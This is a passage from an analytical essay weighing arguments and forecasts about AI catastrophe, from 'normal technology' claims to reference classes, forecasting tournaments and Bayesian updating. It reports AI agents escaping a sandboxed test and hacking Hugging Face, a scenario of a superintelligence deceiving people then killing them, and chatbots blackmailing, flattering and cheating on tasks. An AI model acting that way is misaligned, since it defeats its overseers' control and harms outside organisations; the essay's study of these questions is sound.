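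4. So the effects of AI on society will be gradual, even if AI methods improve suddenly.
5. People will therefore have time to adapt, and a system will have to prove itself on small tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly would never get as far as running a factory.

Some of their evidence is about AI itself. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A program for detecting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases on hospital wards. Failures like this make hospitals cautious about using AI.

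The rest of the argument is about how institutions respond. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made neglect expensive. The journalist Derek Thompson, summarising the argument, lists "an early period of safety chaos" among the normal features of a new technology, along with financial bubbles and lost jobs.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on LessWrong, objects to the third step. The effects of AI may well arrive gradually at first, but that wouldn't show that AI is like past technologies, because the early growth of something unprecedented could be gradual too.

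The most detailed reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look mostly at courts and hospitals, which are among the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to decide on its use, and another which found that use of AI by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. When the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, its owners took it down only briefly, and millions of people continued to ask it questions. In *AI 2027*, the same group's scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people, the adopters who matter most are the AI companies, which need no one's permission to use their own models.

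They also deny that the history of self-driving cars reveals a limit on how fast AI can progress. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades spent developing self-driving cars show how much practice the machines of that period needed, and later machines may need less.

Both sets of adoption figures can be right. A doctor who occasionally asks a chatbot for a second opinion counts as a user but adds almost nothing to total hours of use or to the hospital's productivity. Productivity is the better measure for a forecast about jobs, but for a forecast about danger, it may matter more that a reckless person can use the system on the day it comes out.

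Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this last point in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They write that slow diffusion supports their forecast about jobs but not their view of misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI. On misuse they rely instead on the history of computer worms. When worms began to spread through the internet, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites, and the damage ran to billions of dollars. Society kept using computers and improved its defences, with better software updates, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a while. An AI system that acted against its makers wouldn't have to wait for adoption either, so skeptics need the argument about improved defences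 for that danger too.

In July 2025, members of the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. In their joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), "strong AGI" means systems that learn, adapt and act on their own at least as well as the best humans. All the signatories agree that AI will be a normal technology until such systems exist, and that it would not be normal at all if somebody built and deployed them within a decade.

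*AI 2027* predicts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree. They think that nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long experience in the real world. The history of electricity can't settle this disagreement, because dynamos didn't have to learn anything before factories could use them.

### The bomb and other sudden changes

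German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and less than seven years later an American bomb destroyed Hiroshima. The bomb weighed under five tonnes but released as much energy as about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, making it more than 3,000 times as powerful as the same weight of ordinary explosive. Electricity had spread slowly through industry because thousands of owners had to rebuild their factories to use it. The bomb required an enormous project, but only one government had to decide to build and use it. If a few AI systems could cause a catastrophe, slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent it.

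Skeptics can reply that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so even an abrupt and terrible invention left people time to build some controls. Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons for accidents with civilian AI. Countries raced to build weapons but not power stations, because a reactor accident mostly hurts the country that has it, and public opposition held the industry back. However, their analysis leaves out military AI, where a race like the one for the bomb seems most likely. They point out that controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to make, while the techniques for building AI are widely known. They use this to argue against restricting who may have AI, but it also makes humanity's survival of the nuclear age a less reassuring precedent.

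One famous case can't show how common such jumps are. In 2020, AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported how abruptly 37 technological trends had moved. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. Ten events clearly equalled more than a century of progress. The first nuclear weapons equalled about 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per unit of weight. The others included the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic in 1858, the first non-stop flight across it in 1919, and a new superconducting material in 1987.

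The AI Impacts study is good evidence that technology sometimes jumps, but weak evidence that AI will. Ten events in 37 trends is not a fair estimate of how often jumps happen, because AI Impacts picked many of the trends after somebody suggested that they contained one. A jump on one measure may also matter little. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, was much larger than any ship before it but lost money carrying passengers. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable broke down within weeks. Even the atomic bomb was not clearly a jump in explosive power per dollar.

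In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson looked for abrupt changes in the whole economy and described two million years of growth as a sequence of *growth modes*, long periods in which output doubles at a roughly steady rate. Output doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years or so under farming, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. Farming therefore sped growth up by a factor of nearly 280, and industry by a factor of 60. Another speedup in that range would make the world economy double every three weeks to three months, and governments that take years to pass a law would have trouble keeping up.

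The pattern consists of only two transitions, and the figures for hunters rest on guesses about population size. Hanson's model is also about growth rather than danger, and he has argued for years against Yudkowsky's expectation of a sudden AI takeover.

Such curves can fail when extended into the future. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues found that world population had been growing faster and faster, and calculated that it would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if the pattern held. Cuthbertson (2026), in *A 1960 study predicted the world will end today. Here's why*, reports that the forecast stayed accurate until the 1990s. Then birth rates fell, and the United Nations now expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in 2084. Von Foerster's curve failed after three decades of accuracy because it left out a change in behaviour, and Hanson's curve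 has even less support because it rests on only two transitions.

### The arrival of a more capable species

People who fear an AI catastrophe often compare advanced AI with our own species. Gorillas now survive only if humans let them, because an ape with greater abilities evolved. Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem". When *Homo sapiens* spread from Africa across the world, within roughly the last 70,000 years, there were at least four other human species, all now extinct: the Neanderthals, the Denisovans, *Homo floresiensis* in Indonesia and probably *Homo luzonensis* in the Philippines. Our ancestors may have wiped them out without planning to, by taking the land and food they lived on. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill people in the same way.

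The causes of these extinctions are disputed. Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups that may have been inbred, and the climate was changing sharply. Our species may have outcompeted them or brought new diseases. It also partly absorbed them, since most people outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, and some people in Oceania also get several per cent from Denisovans. The moa, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand, are a clearer case of humans causing an extinction. They vanished within about two centuries of the first human settlement, and no major change in climate contributed. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because a computer program is very different from hunters with dogs and fire.

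Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison because they don't think human power comes from intelligence. People today have much the same brains as people 50,000 years ago, but they can alter the climate because of the knowledge and tools accumulated since. *Homo sapiens* also lived alongside other human species for most of its roughly 300,000 years, so intelligence alone was not enough to displace those species quickly.

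People concerned about AI can accept all this. If power comes from accumulated knowledge, machines that copy what they learn to one another almost at once should gain power faster than people did. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that AI is a tool, so its power belongs to whoever uses it. The comparison with extinct humans instead treats AI as the newcomer species, so it will mainly convince people who already see advanced AI as an agent.

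### Predictions of doom that failed

Another historical argument is about the people who make the predictions. Its premises are rarely written out, but they are roughly these:

1. People have predicted catastrophe again and again.
2. Their predictions failed.
3. The prediction about AI is another of the same kind.
4. So it will probably fail too.

**People have often predicted catastrophe.** This first premise is true, but popular fear of technology is quite recent. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds no such fear when the Industrial Revolution began. In the late nineteenth century some intellectuals worried that civilisation would collapse when the coal ran out, but the public took little notice. Ordinary people first feared a technological apocalypse after the First World War, when writers everywhere warned that ever deadlier weapons would destroy civilisation. The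 essay still suggests that people want more of these stories than there are true ones. The history it recounts is partly evidence against this, because the public became frightened after machine guns and artillery had killed millions.

**Not all the predictions failed.** Biologist Paul Ehrlich's prediction of mass starvation in *The Population Bomb* (1968) failed outright, as did the prediction that the world would end with a cycle of the Mayan calendar in December 2012. But the usual lists of failed predictions include some that scientists hardly made. The philosopher Neil Levy points out in *Dreaming of the End of the World* (2024) that most of the relevant scientific papers of the 1970s predicted warming, not the new ice age that climate change skeptics like to mention.

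Lists of failed warnings also leave out the ones that came true. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections and expected a global pandemic. "Base-raters" replied that the world seldom changes quickly and that frightening forecasts relied on unproven assumptions. The AI Futures Project uses the case to argue that people shouldn't act as if they were safe merely because they are uncertain. One case proves little. The project's researchers also mention the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, when the base-raters would have been right.

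A third group of forecasts did not come true because people acted on them. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer is recovering. Anyone who counted only outcomes would treat this warning as a failed forecast, like Ehrlich's prediction of famine. The millennium bug is harder to classify. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars to stop computers from failing on 1 January 2000, and little went wrong, even in countries that had spent far less. Acting on a warning may also not be enough to prevent a disaster. Fear of another great war helped to create the League of Nations and a 1922 treaty that limited warships, but neither prevented the Second World War.

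Warnings can even add to a danger. At a conference held in Vienna on the date von Foerster had predicted for doomsday, researchers discussed whether predictions of doom help to prevent catastrophe or make it worse. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) describes the fear that such predictions serve as "a perverse advertisement for a new technology's power".

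Anyone who checks past predictions of human extinction will find that they all failed, whether the risk was tiny or large, because nobody would be left to check if one had come true. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the failed predictions as evidence that the risk is low. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen, hears them fire and finds himself alive. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. By the same reasoning, our long survival is some evidence that the past was not very dangerous, but it is weaker evidence about a danger that did not exist until recently.

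Levy thinks we should discount frightening forecasts somewhat, because people enjoy stories about the end of the world. He suggests asking whether forecasters really believe what they predict, what evidence they offer and how many experts agree. In a poll from May 2012, 8% of people around the world said the world would end that December, yet hardly anyone took out a large loan in the hope of never repaying it. Climate scientists, by contrast, hold their evidence to a high standard, and some have decided not to have children. Relatively few experts accepted Ehrlich's predictions. Levy thought it too soon to say which of these cases the experts who fear AI resemble.

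Warnings about AI now have a little more support than Ehrlich's had, by Levy's account. Coxon gave up a job and the prospect of valuable shares, and many of the AI researchers in the 2022 survey gave disaster a substantial probability. But people can sincerely believe a prediction that turns out to be wrong. A few followers of William Miller, an American preacher who expected Christ to return in the 1840s, reportedly abandoned their businesses before his prediction failed.

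In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) asks what made earlier fears fade. After Newton published his laws, nobody knew whether the planets would stay in their orbits or eventually collide. Mathematicians worked on the problem through the eighteenth century and found the solar system more stable than people had feared. Fear of nuclear war has also declined, and Schliesser would like to credit good government but isn't sure he can. He doubts that any facts we are likely to discover could remove the fear of AI, because AI systems may soon build their successors in ways that people can't inspect in time.

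The concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate did name such a fact. A theoretical solution to alignment that experts accepted would have removed most of their worry. They didn't expect one by 2030, so Schliesser may still be right about what is likely. But their answer makes the fear of AI look more like the fear for the planets than like the Mayan prophecy, because believers in the prophecy were not waiting for a theoretical result that could reassure them.

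Specific forecasts about a technology are often wrong. A guide on Narayanan and Kapoor's site, AI as Normal Technology, notes that AI has not manipulated elections in the way many people predicted, while the harm that chatbots have done to some users' mental health surprised most observers. This is a reason to doubt both detailed stories of catastrophe and detailed assurances of safety.

### Choosing a reference class

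To turn history into a probability, a forecaster picks a *reference class*, a group of past cases that resemble the new one, and finds the *base rate*, how often the outcome occurred among them. With few cases the raw rate can mislead, because something that has not happened in 24 tries may still be possible. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who also worked on the stability of the solar system, gave a rule for this. If an outcome occurred *s* times in *n* cases, the chance that it occurs in the next one is

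(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that the cases are alike and independent, and that every possible probability of the outcome was equally likely before anyone observed the cases. In effect, it adds two imaginary cases to the observed ones, one with the outcome and one without.

In *Economic Transformations* (2005), the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar list 24 technologies that transformed society, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. None led to human extinction, so if AI is the next item on the list, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it will at (0 + 1)/(24 + 2), or about 4%. If AI is instead the arrival of a more capable species, the relevant cases are the four extinct kinds of human, and the same rule puts our chance of extinction at (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 83%.

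Both counts are open to dispute. The list of 24 technologies includes biotechnology and nanotechnology, whose effects are far from complete, and leaves out gunpowder and nuclear weapons, because the economists were interested in growth rather than danger. Some researchers count Neanderthals as part of our own species, and newer dating of *Homo luzonensis* leaves it unclear whether that species was still alive when ours arrived. The table shows how much such choices matter.

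| Reference class | Extinctions | Cases | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transforming technologies | 0 | 24 | 3.8% |
| The same, without biotechnology and nanotechnology | 0 | 22 | 4.2% |
| A longer list of 1,000 inventions | 0 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other human species after ours spread | 4 | 4 | 83% |
| The same, without *Homo luzonensis* | 3 | 3 | 80% |
| The four human species and the seven living species of non-human great ape | 4 | 11 | 38% |

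Both estimates change little when the details are corrected but a great deal when the class is widened or narrowed, and the historical record gives us no way to decide how wide it should be. Adding the bicycle and the zip fastener would lower the estimated danger of AI to 0.1%, though neither is evidence about AI. Adding chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans lowers the other estimate by more than half, even though all seven of their species are endangered.

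The rule's starting point is also odd, because it gives a 50% chance of extinction before the first case, the domestication of plants. On its assumptions, the chance of surviving all 24 technologies was (1/2) × (2/3) × (3/4) × … × (24/25), or 1/25, and few historians think our survival was that unlikely.

Counting only human extinctions also leaves out catastrophes that fell short of extinction. On the economists' list, the three-masted sailing ship counts as a technology humanity came through safely. But it carried Europeans to the Americas with smallpox and other diseases, which by many estimates killed most of the population there.

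Someone unsure which class is right can combine them. If they give a 10% chance to AI being like a new species and 90% to its being like another technology, they get 0.1 × 83% + 0.9 × 3.8%, or about 12%. Most of that 12% comes from the new-species term, and they had to base its 10% weight on something other than history.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI risk has no useful reference class, so numerical estimates of it are only personal judgements. The AI Futures Project replies that the same is true of nuclear war. There has been one nuclear war in about eighty years, and skilled forecasters still disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in another. Few people would say that governments should ignore the risk for that reason.

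### How people behave and how machines behave

Narayanan and Kapoor use the history of electricity to forecast how fast AI will spread, but deny that history can be used to estimate its risk. These positions are compatible because they concern different things. How fast an economy adopts a technology depends largely on managers, workers, customers and regulators, who have not changed much since 1900. History is therefore good evidence that a whole economy will take years or decades to reorganise around AI, but it doesn't show how much one company could do with its own models in a month.

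People also use history to judge whether society would respond to early trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where people can usually tell what failed in a crash and whom to blame, with social media. The self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence over safety. Researchers still argue about what social media does to its users, and regulators have been slow. The ozone treaty succeeded when scientists could name the gases responsible and industry could make substitutes. Climate scientists have had a strong case for decades, but countries have failed to agree on who should pay, and Schliesser is struck by how little interest people who worry about AI take in that failure.

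So a response is likely if the early accidents with AI are visible, easy to trace and cheap to prevent, and less likely if the faults are hidden or the remedy would be expensive for powerful companies and countries. Steamboat and aviation rules came after fatal accidents, which worked because society survived those accidents and could make rules afterwards.

The historical record contains no comparable evidence about how machines more capable than people would behave. None of the 24 technologies had goals of its own, and the extinct humans did not face something they had designed and could test. In their joint statement, the two teams say that alignment remains unsolved even for current systems and that nobody should rely on it as the only defence. Both sides have to study existing AI systems for evidence about what a more capable one would do.

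## How each side reads progress in AI itself

Since the 1950s, people have been forecasting what machines will be able to do, and enough of those forecasts can now be checked to compare the two sides' records. Some skeptics expected AI to stall at points that it soon passed. Some enthusiasts, and some people who feared AI, predicted human-level machines by dates that passed without them. There is also a short record, starting in the summer of 2026, of what AI agents do when their makers' restrictions fail.

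### Doubts that came too soon

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that debates with an audience vote reward put-downs and that any bets should be about "verifiable predictions, not audience persuasion".

Alexander answered by reviewing Pinker's earlier predictions. He said Pinker seemed to have thought at every stage since 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI was unlikely to get much more intelligent than it already was. In 2022 both men joined a long argument about GPT-3, which could not reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* says that Pinker and Gary Marcus were more impressed by the model's blunders,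 and Alexander by its abilities. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could add up the trophies. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models still failed to work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he wrote of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

Alexander drew up this list to win an argument, and someone who doubts that AI will improve exponentially may still expect it to improve. But Pinker has conceded the main point by admitting, according to IT之家, that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

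Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good argument for expecting this to happen just short of human ability. He thinks people should therefore assume by default that each generation of models will be better than the last. He adds that different abilities have improved together, citing a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' test scores, on subjects from grammar to software engineering. This counts against Pinker's view that intelligence isn't one quantity. Alexander compares that view to a 2017 spoof paper, which argued that no machine could be larger than a human because things can be large in height, width or weight, even though a cruise ship clearly is larger.

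The comparison is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent than a human" means nothing, but it doesn't show that anyone will build the ship. A common factor among today's language models shows that their abilities rise together. It doesn't show how far they will rise, and it is weaker evidence about machines of a different design.

### Dates that came too early

Skeptics point to predictions about AI that did not come true on time. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who worked with Allen Newell on some of the first AI programs, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than it had in 2016. Hinton said that year that he had been thinking only of image analysis,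 and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Yudkowsky's early forecasts were no better. Around 2001 he thought his small institute could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Of these three, only Yudkowsky clearly feared AI when he made his error, and he was just starting to. Simon wasn't worried about machines taking over, and Hinton wasn't yet warning about extinction in 2016. Hinton expected too much from AI in one profession, though he later judged that he had underestimated AI in general at about that time. Excitement about the technology seems to lead people to predict dates that are too early, and both hopeful and fearful people can feel it.

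*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most detailed recent forecast from the concerned side. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people trust it, cures most diseases, ends poverty, and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, pointed out in late November 2026 that the title year was about six weeks away. The forecasters had called 2027 their single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. Pinker's criticism is a little unfair, because 2027 is when the scenario's AI overtakes people, and the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030.

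In early 2026 the forecasters graded their own predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, what the scenario predicts for the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. The forecasters were grading themselves, and one year is a short test, but an error of that size is much smaller than Simon's.

### The tournament forecasts, three years later

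Listing an opponent's worst predictions proves little, because anyone who has talked about AI for long enough has made some bad ones. A fairer test is to ask many people the same questions on the same date and score all their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) did this with its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and experts also predicted many short-range events. In September 2025, FRI scored the predictions that had come due.

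Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated progress in AI. You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, to the progress that occurred on four tests: competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, comprehension of long passages, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

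Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky, two prominent people on the concerned side, had publicly forecast the same achievement a few months before the tournament. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Yudkowsky therefore did better than the typical superforecaster and the typical expert, but 16% is not a bold forecast, and a single event is not enough to rank forecasters.

The tournament's participants underestimated progress in AI but expected too much from clean hydrogen and from machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply slow to believe in new technology. The four AI tests all measured the same surge in language models, so the errors on them are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones.

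### What a good record on capability is worth

The superforecasters predicted AI's abilities less accurately than the experts did, and they also gave AI a much lower chance of causing extinction. But FRI found no clear relation between individual participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of the long-range risk, so the superforecasters' larger errors about AI's abilities don't show that they are wrong about extinction too.

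A good record of predicting AI capabilities is mostly a reason to trust someone on the first of the three questions behind a p(doom), whether far more capable AI will come soon. The other two, whether it would be dangerous and whether society would contain it, depend on other kinds of knowledge. Talking Points Memo reports Marcus's view that most of the insiders who expect extinction know very little about the fields in which they imagine it starting. Someone can correctly predict next year's benchmark scores without knowing how hard it is to make a virus or how governments behave in an emergency.

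Some skeptics do not expect AI to stall, so faster progress than expected would not undermine their position. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has argued that we may already have something like AGI. But he told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that he would put AI on the same list of existential risks as a landing by hostile aliens. Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker unrelated to the "normal technology" argument, expects AI to start improving itself within a year. Yet in a debate with Shapira, in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he put the probability of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", arguing that many AIs will compete with one another and that somebody has to pay for every data center.

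The skeptics in FRI's 2023 debate expected highly capable AI by 2100, but did not expect it to displace humans as the main force shaping the future until about 2450. If similar forecasters badly misjudged three years of AI progress, skeptics who rely on having plenty of time should be less confident in a forecast that spans four centuries. The forecast could still be right, because whatever keeps capable AI from displacing humans sooner may have little to do with benchmarks.

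### Agents that got out of their tests

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents was working on a difficult cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents found ways to communicate, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently looking for help with the test. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI did not notice any of this until Hugging Face told it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since reported other cases in which AI systems hacked into outside organisations, including government ones.

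Many of the concerned see this as what they had warned about. Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment* quotes the journalist Fareed Zakaria's explanation that OpenAI had trained the agents to be persistent, collaborative and resourceful. Their persistence made them keep going when they should have given up, and their talent for collaboration led them to open channels they weren't supposed to have. Nobody had given them a wish to do harm, but people since Wiener had warned that a machine could do harm without one.

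The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) instead attributes the incidents to lapses in oversight and engineering that companies can correct with well-known precautions, such as properly closed test environments and continuous monitoring. The agents used familiar hacking methods, only faster or with more skill. The editorial also notes that newer models, though more capable, often do better on safety tests than older ones.

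The two readings are more compatible than their supporters suggest. Any escape reveals a flaw in the safeguards, so calling this one "an engineering flaw" doesn't explain why the agents went looking for a flaw. But the agents seem to have been trying to do well on a test, and they got as far as they did against a company that wasn't watching, which is weak evidence of how they would have done against one that was. The main disagreement, as with the edited chess file, is about whether better precautions will keep working as models improve.

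The aftermath partly supports the skeptics on a separate point. LeCun had predicted that early failures would be small enough to survive and alarming enough to make people act, and so far this one has been both. OpenAI held back its latest model over safety concerns, and the heads of several AI companies agreed at the White House to internal controls and outside audits. These measures are voluntary, though, and GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* reports that President Trump immediately rejected a proposal to slow development because he feared losing America's lead over China. A consistent observer might become more worried about what agents will do, but slightly less worried that everyone will ignore it.

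### Measured against what skeptics said in 2023

Before these incidents, FRI had asked skeptics what would change their minds. The most useful question in that debate was whether testers would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can spread and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The July incident meets part of that description, since the agents reached real systems and used them without permission, but it doesn't show that they could have kept themselves running once people tried to stop them. Some skeptics also said they would be most impressed by something different, such as an AI interfering in an election on its own initiative. Skeptics who have barely changed their views are therefore being consistent with what they said earlier.

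The skeptics probably should have raised their estimates a little. A skeptic with the group's median views would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, rising to 1% if testers reached that conclusion, and would see a 1% chance that they would. Agents that break out of a test and hack a company make such a conclusion by 2030 look considerably more likely than 1%. If the skeptic now gave it 20%, a figure invented for illustration, and changed nothing else, the overall risk would have to rise to about 0.27%. That is nearly three times as high, but still far below the estimates of the concerned.

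### Why shared evidence leaves the gap open

At the end of the 2023 debate, the median concerned participant put the risk at 20% and the median skeptic put it at 0.12%. The table shows how evidence of different strengths would change the estimates of two people who start from those figures and agree on how strong the evidence is. The likelihood ratios are illustrative, not estimates for any real event.

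| Likelihood ratio | Concerned: 20% becomes | Skeptical: 0.12% becomes | Gap, from 19.9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (three times likelier if the danger is real) | 43% | 0.36% | 42.5 points |
| 1/3 (three times likelier if it is not) | 7.7% | 0.04% | 7.7 points |
| 208 | 98% | 20% | 78 points |

In the first row, both people draw the same lesson from the same event, but because each person's odds triple, the gap between them more than doubles in percentage points.

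The skeptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 to move from odds of about 1 to 832 to odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, where the concerned participant began. An event with a 62% chance of happening if the danger is real, and a 0.3% chance if it isn't, would be about that strong. Five independent events with a ratio of 3 each would be slightly stronger, since 3 to the fifth power is 243. Five similar escapes at companies that use similar training and test environments would not be independent, so together they would be much weaker evidence.

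In practice the two people would disagree about the ratio. Suppose the skeptic thinks badly built test environments are so common that an incident like July's had a 75% chance of happening even if advanced AI is safe, and a 90% chance if it is dangerous. The ratio is then only 1.2, and the skeptic's estimate rises from 0.12% to 0.14%. Finding out how often well-built environments fail would do more to persuade this skeptic than reporting another failure of a badly built one.

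The second row shows why calm years would narrow the gap more visibly than alarming ones. A concerned person's estimate of 20% can fall a long way, but a skeptic's is already close to zero at 0.12%.

### Whether the concerned could ever be wrong

Some skeptics think that calm years would change nothing, because the concerned have arranged their theory so that no observation can count against it. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the company Mechanize made this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares in November 2025. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

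1. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that present training methods will produce AIs with alien goals that would kill everyone.
2. Millions of people use AI every day, in situations that never came up in its training, and almost never catch it plotting against humanity.
3. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, since companies train chatbots to seem friendly.
4. When chatbots misbehave, however, they count it in favour of their theory.
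5. So the theory explains whatever happens and predicts nothing.

Mechanize compares the third step to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. This is possible, but nobody would take the idea seriously without some specific sign. Yudkowsky and Soares cite AI misbehaviour including blackmail in a staged test, cheating on programming tasks, flattery, and Grok's praise for Hitler. Mechanize says humans do all of these things, so they are evidence of human motives rather than alien ones.

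The last point matters less than it seems to. As one reader of the essay replied, a human with superhuman power might also be a disaster, because people have selfish goals that others don't share. The point about friendliness is harder to answer. If misbehaviour is evidence for a theory, its absence has to be evidence against it, though not necessarily equally strong evidence. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being caught in serious misbehaviour if AI is dangerous and a 10% chance if it isn't. Catching it would triple the odds that AI is dangerous. Not catching it would multiply them by 70/90, or about 0.78, which would lower an estimate of 20% only to about 16%. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore reasonably give good behaviour little weight, but they have to give it some, and a long run of it ought to add up.

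Other readers replied that the argument is about very capable systems, so the worst behaviour might not appear until it was too late to be useful as evidence. They also complained that when researchers produce an early example, skeptics call the setting artificial. That objection has been harder to make since the July incident, which involved a real company, Hugging Face. But the incident also supports Mechanize's claim that people mostly get what they train for. OpenAI trained its agents to be persistent without thinking through what that would mean, and got agents that wouldn't give up.

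Bets can make part of the dispute testable, as Pinker suggests, though nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die. The economist Bryan Caplan solved this problem in 2017 by paying Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still here on 1 January 2030. A win for Caplan would refute an early date for extinction, but not the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone whenever it arrived. Mechanize is right to want predictions about weaker systems to test that claim.

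### Whether skeptics move the goalposts

The concerned make the opposite complaint, that skeptics name something AI can't do and, once AI does it, name something else. Alexander's list is one example, and Shapira's debate contains a clearer one. Shapira asked Narayanan whether an incident far more shocking than July's might make him take doom seriously. Narayanan replied that he already expected "way, way crazier" things to happen, and still ruled out the death of all humans. If someone really assigns that outcome a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero. That would be a worse case of what Mechanize complains about than anything in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

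Still, a skeptic who loses one argument and turns to another may have held both all along. Pinker had already dismissed AI takeover scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and his view that intelligence brings no urge to dominate doesn't depend on how good language models become, so he can consistently keep it even after being wrong about them.

Most skeptics who admit they underestimated AI should raise their estimate of the risk. Suppose a skeptic once gave a 10% chance that AI would surpass people this century and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it did, for an overall risk of 0.1%. If progress has since persuaded the skeptic to raise the 10% to 90%, the overall risk becomes 0.9%, nine times as high, even though the 1% hasn't changed. A skeptic who admits to having underestimated AI but still says 0.1% has either found a new reason to think catastrophe unlikely, which they should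 explain, or shifted their standards to keep the same conclusion.

### People who changed their minds

Dario Amodei is the most prominent person who publicly changed position in 2026. His company had been competing to build more capable models, but in September he wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve them. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* identifies the two reasons he gave as the attack on Hugging Face and the prospect that AI will soon be able to improve itself without human help. He changed his mind about what companies should do, which doesn't necessarily mean he now puts the risk above his earlier estimate of 10 to 25%.

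GZERO Media suspects a further motive, since AI companies are short of the money and construction capacity they need for data centers and might benefit from a slowdown. The possible motive is a reason to give little weight to Amodei's alarm by itself, but it does not affect his two reasons, which anyone can check. The first is an event that embarrassed his main competitor, not him.

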